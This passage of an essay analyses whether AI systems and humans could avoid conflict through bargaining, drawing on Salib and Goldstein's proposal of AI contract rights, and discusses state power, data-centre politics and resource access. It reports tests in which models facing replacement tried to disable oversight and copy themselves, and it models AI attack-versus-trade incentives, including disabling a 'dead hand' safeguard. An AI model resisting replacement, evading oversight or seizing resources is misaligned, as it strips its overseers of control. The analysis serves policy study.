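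A large advantage in striking first can also prevent agreement. In the $100 example, if the side that attacked first won three times out of four, attacking first would be worth $55, and no division could give both sides that much.

These models wrongly treat people as a single side. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build AI, and identifies their inability to trust each other's promises as the main danger. People might therefore fight each other over AI well before any AI could bargain for itself.

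### Making deals with AI systems enforceable

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using ordinary business to build the missing trust. At present AI systems are their developers' property. A company would gladly replace a system that shared 40 per cent of its goals with one that shared 80 per cent, so a system that cared about its goals would have a reason to resist. The company and the government behind it would then have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein use invented numbers for what each side gains:

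| | If the other side attacks | If the other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Do not attack | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down is unreliable too, because people would lose whatever the AI systems gained from it. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer peace, and people would need to keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if an unanswered attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

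Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, a deal small enough for a court to enforce. If each side gains 3 units of value from each deal, 1,667 deals give it 5,001 units, slightly more than it would gain from a surprise attack. They wrote in Lawfare that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states.

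Trade makes peace possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. If one side expects an attack, attacking first still brings it 1,000 instead of nothing. Let V be the total value of the expected trade and q the chance that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is better than attacking when:

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

| Expected number of deals | How sure each side must be that the other will keep the peace |
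|---|---|
| 1,667 | 99.9 per cent |
| 2,000 | 50 per cent |
| 4,667 | 10 per cent |

A long future of trade therefore makes peace much more stable, which supports the proposal. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only up to a point. If each deal counts for a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI that cared about 20 per cent less for each later year would be close to that limit.

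A larger problem is that the 5,000 from an attack is a one-time gain. In reality the winner would also keep the loser's land and power stations, which would go on producing. If they yielded 4 units in the time a deal yielded 3, the total from trade would never catch up with the total from attacking. Armstrong's AI faces the same choice when it compares a person's cat videos with what it could make from the person's energy.

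Salib and Goldstein accept that the plan fails if human work loses its value, or if AI is limited by energy, which people also need. They also restrict it to AI of moderate power, since an AI that could easily overpower humanity would have little need to trade. They suggest in passing a "dead hand", a system that would destroy things the AI valued if it took over. The AI could then stand to lose enough by fighting to make a bargain possible, but it would also have a reason to disable the system first.

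There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914, even though neither could have replaced the other's workers with copies of its own, as advanced AI might be able to do with human workers.

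Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some rights that people have. AI systems would have no right to privacy, because it could hide dangerous abilities, and no right to improve or copy themselves freely. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on voting, and note that non-citizens and foreign companies can already enforce contracts in American courts although they cannot vote.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that giving AI systems rights would eventually prevent people from shutting them down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, which quotes his interview with the Guardian, replies that human rights law already balances one group's rights against another's. Judges could presumably let people shut down a dangerous system and pay compensation afterwards. But Bengio's objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would give AI systems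 a right to sue over deliberate destruction. Salib and Goldstein include this right because an AI that people could freely destroy would be negotiating under a threat.

The proposal to give AI systems contract rights could also replace a violent loss of resources with a lawful one. An AI that can own property doesn't need to spend its earnings on food or retirement, so it can save them and buy farmland. Even if every contract were enforced equally, people could still lose their homes when rents rose. Owners can also gain political power, as the East India Company did after starting with trading rights. Contract rights would therefore have to come with limits on what AI systems could own, and people would need enough authority to enforce those limits.

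### States that no longer need their citizens

People could keep all legal authority over AI and still lose influence over the governments that exercise it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in wars. In return, governments have had to offer schools, services and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy by educating a workforce that later demanded a say in government.

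The US federal government got about 84 per cent of its 2024 revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. If AI did most of the work, much of that revenue would have to come from AI companies or AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can pay off the people whose support they need and give less attention to everyone else. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain the law, and citizens might find the result impossible to understand.

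This argument is weaker where it relies on taxes alone. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and is still one. Pensioners in rich countries often receive more from the state than they pay in, but politicians still court them because they vote. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little say over their governments but mostly live comfortably, so losing political influence doesn't necessarily mean losing food or energy.

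Security is more worrying, because elections protect people only if someone will remove a government that ignores the result. Until now rulers have needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with obedient drones and automated surveillance would not face such refusals, and it could break up protests before they grew.

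Using the state to protect people from markets could make this worse. If people lost their wages and lived on payments from a tax on AI, they would depend on the government while having less leverage over it. A half share of land rent would keep Ana housed only while officials kept paying it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since protection from the economy would depend entirely on the state. Spreading property widely among citizens would partly protect them, though a government strong enough to ignore its voters could also confiscate their land.

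### Who decides now

In 2025 and 2026, people often used political authority against AI companies. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre proposals for a year. In February 2026, legislators in New York proposed a pause of at least three years. Ireland's regulator replaced an effective stop on new grid connections around Dublin with a rule that new data centres must provide their own generation or storage. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator disconnect large new users during an emergency, which gives homes some priority.

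Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national halt to new data centres. Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion, favours a legal limit that would probably be looser than the hard cap he attributes to Sanders. A one-year pause would delay the industry's growth by a year, whereas a cap on its share of electricity would apply for as long as the cap remained in force, however fast the industry could otherwise grow.

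Local governments have limited power to protect resources that cross their borders. A county that refuses a data centre may see it built in the next county, drawing on the same aquifer. Customers throughout PJM's area pay for capacity, so a ban in one state would only partly protect its households from demand in the other twelve. National governments can also work around local refusals. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make federal land available for data centres and to speed up their permits.

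Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal standing to AI, animals and parts of nature such as rivers. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, running companies or marrying. These measures would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They might not keep AI systems from controlling property, because someone could set up a company to own the property and bind it to follow an AI's instructions.

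Governments are also handing some of their own decisions to AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as a minister and said it would take over public procurement. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it. That December a court put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest in an inquiry into rigged tenders, so the people behind the system still mattered. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft laws. Since January 2026 Medicare, America's public health insurance scheme for older people, has used companies' AI in six states to screen requests for certain treatments, although a clinician must make any final refusal.

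None of these systems holds authority of its own. People appointed them and can overrule them or switch them off, and their decisions bind others only because officials and courts treat those decisions as the government's. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models, told that systems with different goals would replace them, tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere. Success would have let them escape someone else's authority, but to have authority of its own, an AI would need others to obey it even when its owners objected.

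The boundary could still blur even if the law stayed the same. Suppose an official has eight hours to check 480 recommendations, or one minute for each, and must write a justification for every rejection. The official will approve nearly all of them. Software reviewers have already responded to large volumes of AI-written code in much the same way. Even a simple automated system can end up in this position. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude averaging formula to claim unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned it in 2019. Reversing those decisions took years, and a similar reversal would take longer if the officials who understood the old system had left.

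### Ample resources out of reach

Taking authority over a resource is interference competition, because it keeps a rival away from the resource even if it isn't scarce. The algae in Gause's lake kept *Vorticella* away in this sense. For example, someone with authority over a field can fence it off and leave it empty.

England's enclosures show how a change in law can deprive people of a resource that is no scarcer than before. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure bills, covering about a fifth of the country. Many villagers had grazed a cow or gathered firewood on land that now belonged solely to someone else. The land was as fertile as before and often produced more food, but those who had used it without a legal title lost access and usually got little or nothing in return. Most of them couldn't vote in parliamentary elections.

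The same could happen to people under an AI industry with enormous supplies of energy. Suppose there are 100 units of usable land, people need 10, and the rules let them use 50. If whoever makes the rules cuts people's share to 8 units, people will have less than they need even if nobody uses the other 92. Better farming or cheaper solar panels would help only on land they were still allowed to enter.

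Authority can also protect a population that would lose an open contest, by reserving a share of the supply for it. Doubling the supply doesn't help the weaker competitor in Tilman's model, but it can help a population with a reserved share. If the supply in the example doubled to 200 units, an 8 per cent share would be 16 units, which is enough for people to live on.

Wild animals already depend on rules of this kind. Governments have set aside about 17 per cent of the world's land as protected areas, and some species would probably have died out without them. The animals have no authority over those areas, and governments sometimes shrink them to make room for mines or farms.
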